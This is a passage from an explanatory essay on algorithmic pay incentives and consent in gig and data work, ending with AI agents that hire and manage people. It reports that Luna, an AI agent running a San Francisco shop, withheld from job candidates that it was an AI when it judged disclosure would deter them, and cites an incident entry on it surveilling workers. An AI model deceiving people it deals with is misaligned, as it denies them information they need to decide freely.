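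There is some reason to take the stronger explanation seriously. In a 2024 call with investors, which Binns and colleagues quote, Uber's chief executive spoke of targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, and of offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, but the same records would also show who accepts low offers. DiDi's bonus program deliberately leaves out drivers' identities, so a company can run such a system without them.

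Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) covers seven companies in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Amazon Flex. Its researchers interviewed 95 platform workers between 2021 and 2023, according to the text that Common Dreams (2025) republished. Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers' Rights* (2025) reports their conclusions that the companies often end up paying less than the state or local minimum wage, and that six of the seven use opaque rules to set pay and assign jobs. Interviews with 95 people can establish that these things happen, but not how often. Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025) describes a separate global report, which found that only four of 16 platforms ensured a minimum wage.

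### Games tied to output targets

Some employers attach a game to a job that already has a quota. In 2019, the Washington Post reported that Amazon had put games such as MissionRacer on screens at some warehouse workstations. As workers picked or stored items, their virtual cars moved along a track, and they could race against colleagues. Amazon said taking part was optional.

Players probably found the shift less dull, and a defender of the collaboration view could reasonably count that as a benefit. But someone who turns off the game still has to meet the speed target. Amazon gains if players work faster, while players gain only a more interesting hour unless the company shares the proceeds. And if enough people speed up for fun, managers may come to expect the new pace of everyone, including those who never played.

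In 2011, the columnist Steve Lopez described in the Los Angeles Times how large screens in Disneyland's hotel laundries displayed workers' names and output, with colours to indicate who was keeping up. Workers could not opt out of the system, which they called the "electronic whip". They objected mainly to the pressure and to having their colleagues watch them fall behind, rather than to hidden influence, since they knew what the system was for. With the same count on a private screen and no penalty attached, they could have tracked their output without being threatened.

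### What drivers gain from choosing their hours

The strongest evidence in the companies' favor concerns flexibility. Chen and colleagues studied 197,517 Uber drivers in 20 American cities between September 2015 and April 2016 to learn how much drivers valued deciding, hour by hour, whether to work.

Chen and colleagues start from the reservation wage, the least a person would accept to work in a given hour. Someone who would drive on Tuesday afternoon for as little as $12 and expects to earn $20 gains $8 from that hour, which they call the driver's surplus. They inferred reservation wages from people's choices. A driver who works on Tuesday for $15 an hour but stays home on Saturday, when she could earn $25, evidently has a higher reservation wage on Saturday.

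They then estimated how much the same drivers would gain under stricter rules, at the same rates of pay.

| Arrangement | Median surplus per week |
|---|---|
| Drivers choose every hour freely | $154 |
| Drivers can't react to events within the day | $49 |
| Drivers must work full eight-hour shifts, as in a taxi | $19 |

The freedom to react at short notice, for example when a child falls ill, accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The median driver would have needed 54% more pay to give it up. Drivers did use this freedom, and one who worked a particular three-hour block one week had only a 47% chance of working it the next. In about half of all weeks, drivers worked 12 hours or less.

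Uber supplied the data for the study, which Chen and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. One of the four researchers worked for Uber, and another had worked there and still held stock options. Their agreement let Uber check how they presented confidential information, but not influence the findings.

A more basic problem is that everyone in the sample had already chosen this kind of work, so they presumably valued flexibility more than most people do. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with applicants to a call centre, most of whom would give up little pay for a flexible schedule. The taxi shifts used for comparison are also more rigid than many ordinary jobs, in which employees can call in sick or swap a shift. The study dates from when a surge raised the passenger's fare and the driver's pay in proportion, before dynamic pricing separated the two.

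The size of the surplus is also a poor measure of whether a deal is fair. A driver who is desperate for rent money will accept $6 an hour where someone with savings would want $15, so by this method the desperate driver gains more from the same $20.

People can reasonably prefer a job to their alternatives and still want its terms to improve, and surveys suggest that many workers do. In one survey that Chen and colleagues cite, drivers named flexibility as a reason for working with Uber, and many treated it as a second job. Egyptian data workers valued being able to work from home, and American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity valued flexible work, but both groups had serious complaints. Binns and colleagues cite research in which British platform workers strongly supported more labour rights and representation.

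### Incentive design and bargaining power

Some of these problems come from the way a company designs its incentives, and others from workers having little power to refuse or negotiate. The two kinds need different remedies. A company can quickly replace a lump-sum bonus with a steady one, but that won't help someone whose pay rate is too low.

Pay can be low even when the software is simple. On Mechanical Turk, requesters posted a fixed price for each task, and the median worker earned less than $2 an hour by the simplest measure. Plenty of people were willing to do the work, the minimum wage didn't cover them as contractors, and they had no easy way to bargain together. Egyptian workers whose group was banned for complaining about a pay cut were in a similar position, and better-designed points would not have helped them.

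Long waits also have more to do with workers' position than with bonuses. Uber lets almost anyone qualified log in and doesn't pay them to wait, so extra drivers cost it very little. If it had to pay for waiting time, it would have a reason to limit their number. A limit would raise the hourly earnings of those who stayed, but some people would lose the freedom to log in whenever they liked. Chen and colleagues likewise describe low and uncertain pay as a consequence of letting people work whenever they want.

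The lump sum at the 96th ride, on the other hand, is a design choice, as are a condition that drivers accept 90% of requests and a cut that varies from trip to trip without the driver's knowledge. Stronger legal rights would not automatically remove these. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* points out that if American drivers became employees, they would gain a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to unionise, but Uber and Lyft could still use personalised pay to influence their behaviour. According to Fordham Law News, such pay is currently legal in the United States as long as it doesn't break minimum-wage or discrimination laws.

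The two causes also strengthen each other. A retired teacher who drives because she enjoys talking to passengers can stop at 95 rides without minding the loss of the $100. Domingo had budgeted for that money, so the same offer put much more pressure on him. An incentive that is harmless for people with other income can therefore be unfair to people without it, and a company that checks only the effect on average earnings won't notice.

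### What the companies' records could show

Outsiders could separate these causes much better if they had the companies' data. For ride-hailing, they would need the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for every trip, the time drivers spent waiting, the requests they refused, and how many other drivers were logged in nearby. They would also need to know which drivers got each bonus offer and which did not. If two drivers in the same place at the same time received different offers, researchers could test whether the difference was due to the drivers' past willingness to accept low pay.

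Experiments would be even more convincing, and the companies already run them. Uber assigned its Orange County bonus at random, and DiDi ran a randomised test of its new bonus program. Drivers' revenue rose in DiDi's test, but their hourly earnings could have risen or fallen, depending on how long they worked, including waiting time. Publishing those hours would show which happened in DiDi's program.

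Comparing cities could also help. Suppose a company offered the same quest in two cities but had to pay drivers for waiting time in only one. If drivers' hourly earnings fell only where waiting was unpaid, the unpaid waiting would be the main cause. If they fell in both cities, the quest itself would be the more likely cause.

Uber now shows British drivers a weekly average of its cut, though not the cut on each trip. New York and Chicago publish data on rides, and Colorado requires companies to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. The Colorado law drew on *FairFare* (2025), a project in which 45 American drivers shared records of 76,625 rides. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which the companies kept $7.44, or 30%. The records are useful evidence of how companies divide fares, but 45 drivers are too few to show whether a company singles out particular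 drivers.

Much less data is available on AI training. No public study has recorded this work minute by minute, as the plug-in did for Mechanical Turk. Platforms that monitor their workers may well have such records, including records of abandoned tasks and unpaid waiting. European workers on Outlier could in principle request their data under the same kind of law the Uber drivers used, and pool it.

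## Whether consent settles the matter

Companies often answer complaints about their incentives by pointing out that people agreed to the terms, for example when drivers accepted a contract or players ticked a box. Agreement matters because it can make an hour of labour a job or a gift rather than an imposition. But it does so only under certain conditions, and each condition is harder to meet when the incentive keeps changing after people have agreed.

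### What valid consent needs

To consent to something, people need to have the relevant information, understand it and choose freely. If the arrangement continues over time, they also need to be able to leave it in practice.

Suppose a student signs up in January to check photo labels for 4 cents each, plus a bonus that a program resets every evening. The program is designed to get the most accurate labels for the least money, and it learns from how he responds. Nobody can tell him in January what the bonus will be in March, because the program has not yet learned what he will accept. But the operator can tell him what the program is designed to do, which of his data it uses and how far the bonus can move. "Between 0 and 3 cents, depending on what keeps you working" would give him much more information than "Bonuses may change," which gives him almost none.

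He could read that sentence and still not realise that working through a low bonus tonight may lower tomorrow's. The operator could check his understanding by asking him about this before he starts. If a neural network sets the bonus, the operator may be unable to explain a particular evening's figure, but he may not need that explanation. A borrower can agree to a variable-rate mortgage without knowing how the bank forecasts interest rates, as long as she knows how high the payments could go.

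An arrangement can become less voluntary after someone agrees to it. In January, labeling is a sideline for the student. By June he has given up his shifts at a café because the bonuses were good in the spring. He still clicks "accept" every evening, but refusing is much harder now that he needs the money for rent.

Incentives can also make it harder to leave, as they did for Domingo, the Uber driver who was one ride short of a $100 bonus. Streaks have a similar effect. An operator that wanted people to be able to leave could pay bonuses ride by ride and let people pause a streak without losing it.

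A company might reply that the student consents again each evening, since he sees the price and can turn it down. This is a good reply when each offer stands alone, like eight dollars for one photograph. It is weaker when today's answer affects tomorrow's offers, because he sees the price but not that effect. As a reasonable compromise, he could agree to a rule with stated limits, and the company could ask him again before it changes the program's aim, uses a new kind of data or moves his pay outside the agreed range.

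### A compulsory game at work

Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested how much it matters whether employees accept a game their managers introduce. Professional designers made a basketball game for the sales staff of a young company that sold discount deals from local businesses. A sale to someone who had already contacted the company was a "layup", and a sale from a cold call was a "jump shot". Large screens showed the teams' scores, and random daily bonuses helped losing teams catch up. The winners got champagne but no money.

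The experiment lasted 18 days. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers emailed 448 salespeople and divided them into three groups. One played the game, another had only a leaderboard and the third had neither. *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All*, in strategy+business, instead describes 242 employees in two groups and adds that the game group had to take part.

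People who consented to the game felt better about work, and those who didn't felt worse. The game produced no detectable gain in sales performance, even among those who embraced it, and performance fell slightly among those who didn't.

Mollick and Rothbard measured consent by whether people said they had followed the game closely, understood its rules and found it fair, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An employee could score highly without having had the chance to refuse, so "buy-in" might be a better word. Mollick and Rothbard take the idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who argued in 1979 that factory workers who made a game of beating their quotas came to accept management's terms by playing it.

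The researchers could decide who got the game but not who would like it. They adjusted for differences such as how often people played games outside work and how long they had been at the company. Even so, people who were becoming happier in their jobs for other reasons may have been quicker to embrace the game.

A second experiment looked at where buy-in comes from. About 150 students had to play a game but could choose its theme, either farming or orcs against wizards. Both versions had the same rules and goals. Some students got the theme they had chosen, and others got the other one. Getting their choice made students more willing to embrace the game, while those who didn't get it said they paid less attention.

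The students' choice made no difference to what they had to do, yet it increased their acceptance. A considerate manager could use this result to involve staff in designing a game, but an employer could also get a similar effect by letting warehouse workers pick the colour of their virtual cars without changing the speed target. High buy-in scores are therefore poor evidence that people have agreed to the terms of their work.

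### Two words for reCAPTCHA

The salespeople knew they were playing, but *reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that put website visitors to work on a task most of them had not heard of. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page of an old book or newspaper. If their readings of a word differed, or the word was not in the dictionary, the system showed it to a visitor beside a control word with a known answer. The two words appeared in random order, so the visitor had to try both.

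Anyone who typed the control word correctly passed as human, and the system counted their reading of the other word as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a reading needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two visitors could therefore settle a word if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs, and about 68% of words needed only two people. In a sample of newspaper articles, the system got 99.1% of words right, compared with 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. Visitors deciphered more than 440 million words in the first year.

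How much time visitors lost depends on the alternative. In a test with 1,000 people in each group, people took an average of 13.06 seconds to complete the two-word test and 13.51 seconds to complete a conventional test with seven random characters. Visitors therefore lost no time if the website would otherwise have used the conventional test, but they lost a few seconds if it could have asked for the control word alone.

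Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, reported that most people who were helping to digitise books by solving reCAPTCHA tests were completely unaware of it. Telling them would probably have done the project little harm. Von Ahn and colleagues found many blog posts praising reCAPTCHA, and thought some users complained less about it than about other tests because it helped to digitise books.

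Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had typed two reCAPTCHA words to open a Gmail account, sued the company in 2015 for profiting from her unpaid labour without telling her. Magistrate Judge Corley dismissed the case and did not allow her to amend it (*Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, 2016).

Under the applicable California law, Google had to disclose the second word's purpose only if a reasonable consumer would have thought it important in deciding what to do. Rojas-Lozano did not claim she would have refused to type the word, and her lawyer admitted he had never asked her. Corley thought it "defies common sense" that Rojas-Lozano would have given up free email to avoid typing one word. Corley also found no loss, because Google's profit did not count as damage to Rojas-Lozano and a reasonable consumer would not expect to be paid for a few seconds of typing. State wage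 law did not help her because it protects employees. The court also had to weigh any harm against the free account and the improvements to Google Books and Google Maps.

Corley added that the consumer statute did not apply because reCAPTCHA was neither a good nor a service. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out that this ruling leaves a third kind of dealing between companies and the public, outside the usual rules for marketplaces, and predicted that other defendants would cite it.

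The ruling is sensible as an estimate of one person's loss, but it doesn't settle whether she consented. If a neighbour borrows your bicycle every day while you are at work and always returns it, you may have lost nothing and might have said yes, but you can still object that nobody asked you. The ruling also makes it hard to challenge a company that takes a little from each of many people. By 2008 reCAPTCHA's users were transcribing more than 4 million words a day. Von Ahn and colleagues calculated that this work would otherwise take over 1,500 full-time workers.

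Estimates of the total time are large but rough. In 2007 von Ahn told Carnegie Mellon University that people spent more than 150,000 hours a day on tests of this kind, assuming 60 million tests a day at ten seconds each. For reCAPTCHA alone, suppose people solved 100 million tests a day. They would have spent about 820 million hours in total if each test took 9.8 seconds during the five years of distorted words and an average of 3.5 seconds during the nine years of the later version with tick boxes and pictures. Much of that time produced no labels, and most websites would have used some other test without reCAPTCHA.

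Critics have accused the later version of being a source of free image labels. Google replied, in a statement to The Register quoted in the forum post *Forget security*, that it uses the data only to improve reCAPTCHA and that most customers have moved to a newer version that scores visitors invisibly. The newer version takes no effort from visitors, so the complaint about unpaid labour doesn't apply to it. But visitors who never see a test have even less opportunity to agree or refuse.

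### Pokémon Go players and military drones

Players of Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game in which people catch creatures that seem to appear in real places, had more say. Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that a 2021 update offered in-game rewards for scanning real locations with a phone. Players had to opt in and upload the recording. *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*, from the fan site Pokémon GO Hub, stresses that nobody produced a scan just by walking around and catching creatures.

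The game's developer, Niantic, announced in November 2024 that it would use such scans to build an AI model for navigating the physical world (Kowatek, *Niantic uses Pokémon Go player data to build AI navigation system*, 2024). Scopely has since taken over the game, while a spin-off called Niantic Spatial develops the models. A Fortune article (2026) that also covered Coco's delivery robots put the number of Pokémon Go images at 30 billion.

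In June 2026 Taylor reported that a model trained on players' data could help military drones find their position in war zones. The drone technology involves Vantor, a mapping and satellite-imagery company. According to the technology site The Decoder, Vantor and Niantic Spatial both said that Vantor did not receive the players' scans themselves, which Niantic had used to train its own models. Niantic Spatial added that players had chosen to submit the scans, and that the terms of service and privacy policy at the time covered them.

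The scans were largely voluntary, since the reward was a small item in a game and players could ignore the offer, but players had too little information about how their scans would be used. A player who filmed a statue in 2021 knew that the film would go to Niantic, but could hardly have foreseen the navigation model that the company announced three years later, let alone its use in drones. Many players would happily have helped a game place its creatures more convincingly, but some of them would have refused to help a military drone find its way. The later use is more likely than reCAPTCHA's second word to pass Corley's test of importance, because knowing about it might well have changed players' decisions.

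The players also have no effective way to withdraw. They can stop scanning, but a trained model keeps what it has learned, and removing one person's contribution is difficult. A company that wanted meaningful consent would have to ask players before training, and ask separately about games, commercial robots and military uses. It would get fewer scans for some purposes, because players who objected to a use could withhold their scans from it.

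### Research ethics

The most developed rules on when consent counts are those for experiments on people. The Belmont Report, which an American commission published in 1979 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis, requires that research volunteers receive information, understand it and take part voluntarily. Researchers may withhold information only if the study cannot be done otherwise, the undisclosed risks are minimal and there is a plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. Not telling reCAPTCHA's visitors what the second word was for would probably fail the first of these conditions, because visitors who knew they were helping to digitize books would still have had to type both words.

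The report also warns against undue influence, which includes using an excessive or improper reward to obtain someone's compliance. Critics of crowdwork usually complain that pay is too low, but one offer can raise both concerns. Domingo's bonus adds little to a week's pay, yet at the last ride it might persuade an exhausted driver to take a risk he would normally refuse. An ethics board reviewing such a scheme would need to consider the reward at the moment of decision as well as the weekly total.

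These rules cover fewer people than one might expect. In American regulations, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. Someone who labels a photograph of a dog supplies information about the dog, not herself. If the researchers also vary her bonus to see how it affects her speed, they are collecting information about her, and she probably becomes a subject. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human-Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that whether crowdworkers are human subjects depends on the project in this way. They also identify a loophole in which one team collects the data and another later analyses what the data reveal about the workers, so neither project counts as research on people.

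Programs that learn how workers respond to rewards are thus closer to experiments on people than ordinary labelling is. But American rules on such experiments apply to research meant to produce general knowledge, and mainly when it is federally funded. A company that tests bonuses on thousands of drivers for its own use usually falls outside them. If it followed them anyway, it would have to explain the test and its risks beforehand, submit the plan to independent reviewers and let drivers withdraw without penalty.

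### Affirmative consent and data protection

Jane Im and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard for online platforms in *Yes: Affirmative Consent as a Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Imagining Social Platforms* (2021). They borrowed it from feminist and legal writing on sex, where the absence of a "no" is not a "yes". Consent in this sense is voluntary, informed, specific, revertible and unburdensome. They focused mainly on social media, where strangers can message people who never agreed to hear from them, but the five conditions also apply well to incentives.

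A labelling app would have to leave its streak counter off until a worker turned it on. It would have to request consent separately for the counter, the changing bonus and the use of her data, and make refusing as easy as accepting. Anything she turned off would have to stay off. Uber's ride queue, which drivers could disable but which reportedly came back on after breaks, would fail this condition.

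Two of the conditions conflict when a program changes its offers every few minutes. Asking for specific consent each time would be a burden and would soon teach people to click "yes" without reading. Standing instructions could help. A worker might say once that she wants no offers after ten in the evening and no bonus that depends on an unbroken run, and the program would have to work within those limits.

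European data protection law defines consent similarly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company that relied on a worker's consent to time milestones by her usual bedtime would have to tell her it was doing so and accept a refusal. But it may be able to use a different legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that her rights do not outweigh. European regulators discourage employers from relying on consent, because employees can rarely refuse freely. Workers are often better protected by rights that don't depend on their agreement, such as the right to see their data, which the British Uber drivers used.

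The regulation governs personal data, so it applies less to an incentive that needs little of it. A program that leaves out drivers' identities, as DiDi's does, could put drivers under heavy pressure without building a profile of any driver. A scan of a statue may not contain personal data either.

### Rights that workers cannot sign away

Labour law often limits what workers can agree to. An employee cannot validly agree to work for less than the minimum wage, however well informed she is. The EU's Platform Work Directive extends this approach to people who find paid work through apps. National governments adopted it in October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiation (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

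The directive also regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor and evaluate work. The Brussels Times, in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. Platforms also may not process data about a person's emotional or psychological state, or use automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. According to the preamble, a worker's consent to data processing cannot be assumed to be free, given the imbalance of power. A bonus that kept exhausted drivers on the road might therefore be unlawful even if every driver had agreed to it, though courts have yet to decide how much pressure is undue.

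Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, and unions fear some governments plan to weaken the laws they already have (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that about half of the countries without a law were debating one, while France was still drafting its bill. They say about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Until their own country acts, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

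A global treaty followed in June 2026, when the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first to set binding standards for gig work. It covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management, and applies to online tasks such as data labelling as well as to driving and deliveries. Some protections, including the right to bargain collectively, extend to people who are genuinely self-employed. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so data workers in Egypt, for example, will benefit only if their government ratifies and enforces it.

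### Workers the rules miss

A right against a platform is of limited use to someone who works for another company. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery. A presumption of employment does little for a rider who is already employed by a subcontractor instead of the platform. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms by law to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support the idea. The directive requires countries to protect people who work through intermediaries but lets them decide how.

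Self-employed people have the directive's rights to information and human review, but no right to the minimum wage. People who are not paid have none of these rights, because the directive covers only paid work. Someone who scans statues for Pokémon Go or solves a reCAPTCHA therefore still depends on consumer and data protection law, which did not help Rojas-Lozano.

These gaps are a stronger reason to extend the rules, or combine them with better consent, than to abolish them. A subcontracted rider who can't use the presumption of employment, for example, would gain nothing if everyone else lost it.

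### The charge of paternalism

Some critics object to such rights in principle. They argue that if a driver understands a bonus and wants it, a law that forbids the offer treats her like a child. The objection has some merit, because a ban on lump-sum bonuses would take an option away from drivers who enjoy chasing them, and stricter employment rules could reduce the flexibility that Chen and colleagues found drivers valued highly.

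The charge of paternalism has much less force against rights that restrict only the platform. A driver who has a right to an explanation of her pay doesn't have to ask for one. She can't give up the right in advance, but this can be justified without questioning her judgement. Suppose drivers could waive the right, and the platform sent the best trips to those who did. Each driver would have a reason to waive it to get ahead of the others. Once they all had, they would have lost their explanations without gaining any advantage.

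John Stuart Mill made this argument about working hours in the nineteenth century. He imagined that all workers would be better off with a nine-hour day if everyone kept to it. But anyone who worked ten hours would earn more, so the arrangement would collapse unless a law enforced it. Such a law helps workers get what they want rather than overruling them. The argument works only if most workers do want it, so lawmakers should ask them, preferably through their unions or other representatives.

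A different defence of compulsory protection is that people sometimes turn down what is good for them. The field experiment *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* provides some evidence for this, because the employees who gained most from a workplace mentoring scheme were the least likely to volunteer for it. But the gains were in productivity, which the employer also wanted, and a manager could use the same finding to justify another compulsory basketball game.

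## Whether it matters that the designer is an AI

If a worker has a right to fair pay or to an explanation, someone has a duty to provide it. When a person or a company sets the terms of a job, the worker at least knows whom to ask. AI agents now write some job listings and choose some of the people who do the work. Some critics think this creates new wrongs, while others think an AI agent is just another tool of an ordinary employer.

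### How an agent hires through RentAHuman

Mehta and Deshkumar explain that an agent can hire people on the RentAHuman marketplace through a programming interface, without needing a browser. It can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate and then book one. It can also post a "bounty" that states the task, the price and the number of places, and wait for people to apply. The platform holds the money in escrow until the task is complete.

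Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public listings on 20 February 2026. The median price was $25 per worker, and the median listing had 29 applications. Some requesters sought help with fraud or other abuse. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application and paid nothing. Escrow apparently does little to protect people who start work before a requester accepts them.

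It is hard to establish how many of the requesters are AI systems. In the February count, 32.7% of the listings came through connections designed for software. In the later count, by the MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare, 87% were labelled "human", as Pérez Colomé reports in *Hire a human* (2026).

The two figures for the share of listings from AI, a third and later an eighth, don't show a decline, because the first is based on how listings reached the site and the second on how they were labeled. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 from the programmatic channels. Judged by labels alone, the share not marked "human" rose from 1% to 13%. More agents may have been posting, or requesters may have begun to label their listings more carefully.

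No one can fully check either count. An agent can operate a browser and look like an ordinary visitor, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a minimum for automated posting. The share of tasks that an AI system thought of could be lower, because people's own scripts use the same channels. The labels come from users or the platform, and YeckehZaare warns that the public data cannot confirm them. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents, which would explain how a listing could be labeled "human" and also be automated.

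An outsider would need to see the agent's instructions and a log of its actions to learn who chose a task. Even a worker's account may be misleading. In October someone stood in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site, had come up with the idea and paid the $70.

### A shop with an AI manager

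It is much clearer who chose the staff at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes how the startup rented the premises and left an AI agent called Luna to run the business. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and its only target was to make a profit. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, but by December a screen in the shop named a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*.

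The founders told Good Morning America that Luna advertised for staff on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to a phone interview. Some applicants got an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026).

Andon Labs reports that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them, though it did tell those who asked directly. Its stated reason, quoted by The Next Web, was that disclosure in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But applicants who would be deterred are the ones who need to know. According to Moneywise, Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told reporters he had been wary because of AI recruitment scams.

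Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists surveillance of employees among the problems there. Many shops have cameras, but a human manager rarely has time to watch them all day. Software could, although Luna has been a poor supervisor. An employee told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

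In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented this as an early glimpse of life with an AI boss, but people had prompted much of the decision. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna had forgotten the staff handbook until someone at Andon Labs told it to look. Luna then suggested a formal warning, and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

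Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works there and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, the company promised, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though it added "For now". But according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on Andon Market's website, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. Both accounts can be true, because the company can leave the rota and the stock to Luna and still control pay and dismissal.

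Small decisions also affect people's working lives. When two visitors tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty had to turn down every form of payment because nobody had authorised staff to take any. A human manager might also have failed to authorise them, but staff could probably have phoned that manager.

### How AI managers weigh a worker's enjoyment

Luna's treatment of its staff is only one case. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 800 people and 21 language models decided, as managers, whether to assign each project to an AI system or a human employee. They were told how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with the employee's other work.

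A manager who cared only about results would always choose the more accurate worker. To find out how far people departed from this, Collins and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of giving the employee the task depends on

β₀ + β₁ × (employee's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + β₂ × (employee's enjoyment).

The ratio β₁/β₂ is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy, so a higher ratio means the manager gives enjoyment less weight. In the first experiment, with 200 people, the average ratio was 3.46. If the AI system was 10 points more accurate, the employee's enjoyment of the task would have to reach about 35 points before a typical participant gave them the task. Participants cared more about sparing employees a task they would dislike (a ratio of 3.01) than about giving them one they would enjoy (4.05).

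The other 600 people also learned whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. The last column of this table shows how much enjoyment would outweigh a 5-point advantage for the AI system, leaving aside any general preference for people or machines.

| Who decides | Stakes | Exchange rate | Enjoyment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Low | 2.96 | 15 points |
| People | Medium | 4.03 | 20 points |
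| People | High | 6.11 | 31 points |
| 11 of the 21 models | High | Over 20 | Over 100 points |

The enjoyment scale stopped at 100, so no enjoyment rating could have changed those 11 models' decisions at high stakes. Compared with people, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. A typical AI manager might therefore give workers pleasant tasks when little is at stake but ignore their feelings when a lot is.

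An operator could change the result without mentioning workers, because most of these models will give almost no weight to what the work is like if a company's instructions describe every project as vital. Replacing the model could also change the result, since the 21 models differed widely, even within the same family. Nobody has reported that Luna's staff noticed a difference when Andon Labs changed its model, but a company that changes models should check for one.

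The decisions were hypothetical, and everyone received the employee's enjoyment as a number. Few real employers measure it. The experiment shows that many language models take account of enjoyment when they are told about it, but not that they would ask about it otherwise.

### How people respond to AI managers

People object to AI managers more for some decisions than for others. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, participants read about decisions at work made by either a person or an algorithm. They considered the two about equally fair and trustworthy for assigning tasks and scheduling. For hiring and evaluation, which they thought required human skills, they considered the algorithm less fair and trustworthy.

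Field experiments suggest that knowing an AI is involved can matter as much as what it does. In *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested AI-generated feedback on employees' performance at a company. The feedback raised employees' productivity, but telling them it came from AI lowered it, particularly among those new to the company. A manager who looked only at output would have a reason to keep quiet about the AI, as Luna did with its candidates.

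But Luna may have been wrong to predict that disclosure would deter good applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel report an experiment with 70,000 job applicants, some of whom could choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and they accepted offers about as often as other applicants. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, which may have reassured applicants, so the result doesn't show that they would accept an AI as their employer's only representative.

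These experiments measure acceptance and productivity, neither of which shows whether an arrangement is fair. People who work for a lenient AI manager may like it for the reason Luna's employee gave. They may also accept a biased schedule because they assume software is impartial.

### What an AI designer adds

A shop manager who notices that one assistant never refuses an extra shift can take advantage of that person, but a program that finds the same pattern in its records can use it on everyone who fits, at almost no extra cost. Mistakes can also spread further. If the same model runs ten thousand shops, a worker may meet the same fault in all of them, whereas human managers have different faults, so someone who suffers under one can try working for another.

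Workers find it harder to compare pay offers that are tailored to each person and constantly adjusted. A union can copy a printed list of piece rates, argue about it and check a month later whether the employer has kept to it. If each worker sees a different offer that changes every few minutes, two colleagues who find their pay differs can only guess why, like the brothers who compared their Uber offers.

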